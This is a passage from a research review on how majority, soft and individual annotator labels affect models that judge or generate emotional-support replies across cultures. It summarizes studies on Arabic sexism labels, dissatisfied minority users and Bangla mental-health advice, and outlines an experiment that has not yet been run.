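*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, November 2026) compares all three kinds of label on the same 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect marked which comments were sexist, and they disagreed on 34% of them. The researchers then trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator.

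The choice made almost no difference to how well the models predicted the majority label. Average macro-F1 was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods. To see how closely the models matched the votes, Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated

distance = 2 |s − ŝ|,

where s is the share of annotators who called a comment sexist and ŝ is the model's estimate of it. The average distance was 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with individual labels. Only five of 16 separate comparisons with majority labels showed a clear difference, and in one of those the soft labels did worse.

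Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on disputed comments in seven of eight tests, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. This would happen if a model simply became less certain about every comment. Suppose its estimated probability of sexism falls from 0.95 to 0.80 for every comment it classifies as sexist. The distance between its prediction and the annotators' labels then shrinks from 0.57 to 0.27 where two of three annotators label the comment sexist, but grows from 0.10 to 0.40 where all three do.

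None of the models reliably identified which comments people disagreed about. Given one disputed and one unanimous comment, the best model was less certain about the disputed one 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a simple model based on word counts scored about 59%. A chatbot meant to ask users what kind of reply they want when opinions are divided would need to detect disagreement much more accurately.

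Bazaid and Zubiaga also found that a model can agree with some annotators more than others. Two of the three Moroccan annotators labeled 53% to 54% of the test comments sexist, and the third labeled 35%. GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers prompted instead of training, agreed with the first two 83% to 85% of the time and with the third 73% of the time. The trained models' agreement with the three annotators varied by at most three percentage points.

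GPT-5.6 Terra often classed religious advice as sexist. The researchers examined 89 comments that it called sexist but that most annotators and both trained models did not. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty prescriptions, and all three annotators had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. The counts are rough because only one person sorted the comments into categories. A developer who uses an AI judge for condolences would still benefit from checking how it scores religious consolation.

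The study had only three annotators per dialect, too few to represent a country, and judging sexism is different from judging sympathy. It also examined only labels, without using the models to produce replies or asking users to rate anything.

### Ratings from people who wanted support

*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) used 1,300 existing emotional support conversations in which help-seekers regularly rated how helpful a human supporter's messages were, from one to five stars. It put help-seekers in the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars, which left 18.6% of conversations in the minority.

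"Minority" here means people who were often dissatisfied, whatever their culture or reasons. They may have wanted the same kind of support as the majority. The majority gave high ratings to 94% of messages with an emotional strategy, such as reflecting feelings or reassuring, and to 91% of those with a more practical strategy, such as asking questions or making suggestions. The minority gave high ratings to 44% and 33%, respectively. Both groups preferred emotional strategies, the minority more strongly.

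A single model trained on all users predicted satisfaction much less accurately for the minority than for the majority, with weighted F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.84. (Weighted F1 averages the scores for high and low satisfaction, weighted by how common each is.) When the researchers sorted users into two clusters and trained a model for each, the scores rose to 0.61 for the minority and 0.89 for the majority. This fits Lowmanstone and colleagues' finding that models make larger errors on people who disagree with others, and it suggests that separate models can help.

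The improvement may be less impressive than it looks because the researchers defined the groups by their ratings. A model can therefore do better on the minority by predicting low ratings, without learning what those people wanted. The scores also come from the training round that did best on the validation data. Fu and colleagues then used the two group models to guide the training of a single predictor. Its macro-F1 was 0.02 and 0.06 higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning in two versions and 0.02 lower in a third. They did not train a chatbot on these predictions and test its replies on help-seekers.

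Research on replies for a particular culture has a similar gap. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, had three models write mental health advice in Bangla. The prompts included examples by Bangladeshi psychologists and instructions to consider religion, family relationships and social expectations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models averaged 3.6 to 3.9 for cultural appropriateness, their lowest score of the four criteria. The psychologists' own advice averaged 4.6. But an AI judge, Grok 4, assigned the scores, and psychologists reviewed its decisions. The people whose problems appear in the study did not rate the advice.

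### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which users from minority cultures rate emotional replies from models trained on majority labels, soft labels and individual judgements. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a related ideal experiment, which would train models on feedback from different samples of people and measure the effect on everyone else. The paper approximates this with existing chatbots. It takes samples of 10 to 100 Americans, or of 100 Americans who are all men, all White or all over 45, finds the chatbot each sample rated highest, and looks at how other people rated it. This tests the choice of raters, but not the method of combining their judgements.

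The missing experiment would start with people from at least two cultures who have sought emotional support. They could supply their own messages or use a collection such as the 731 real prompts that Amat-Lefort and colleagues gathered in several languages, mostly about loneliness, stress, relationship conflicts and mental health. Recruitment would need care, because people who have lived abroad may have different response norms from those who never left. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but its annotators were international students and Japanese workers who had lived abroad.

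The wording of the question matters too. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) recruited annotators by nationality and asked them to select the most stylistically appropriate reply for the culture they grew up in. A German annotator could correctly answer that Germans usually acknowledge a loss, but personally prefer to be cheered up. Studies should therefore ask participants which reply they would want themselves and whether they could accept the other one.

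The researchers would then train copies of one starting model on the same judgements, using majority labels, soft labels, group rewards and individual rewards. Each method should get the same number of training pairs, to avoid the problem in the study by Ali and colleagues. The experiment should also include at least two values of β, since majority and soft labels would give nearly the same chatbot if β were small.

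New users who had not supplied any training data would test the models. First they would judge a set of replies twice, some weeks apart, so that the researchers could distinguish people with consistently unusual preferences from people who are unsure. Then they would rate replies to their own messages without knowing which model wrote them, and rate them again a week later, since a reply that hurts at first may help in time. The researchers should report results separately for each culture, for minority users and for the worst-served tenth of users.

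The smaller the difference between methods, the more people a study needs to detect it. In the grief example, "always P" satisfies 23% of group B, and a chatbot that follows the vote satisfies 39%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 130 members of group B for each method. If the methods differed by only three percentage points, say 50% against 53%, it would need about 4,400 for each. Having every participant rate replies from all the models would reduce these numbers, because the study could then compare each person's ratings with one another.
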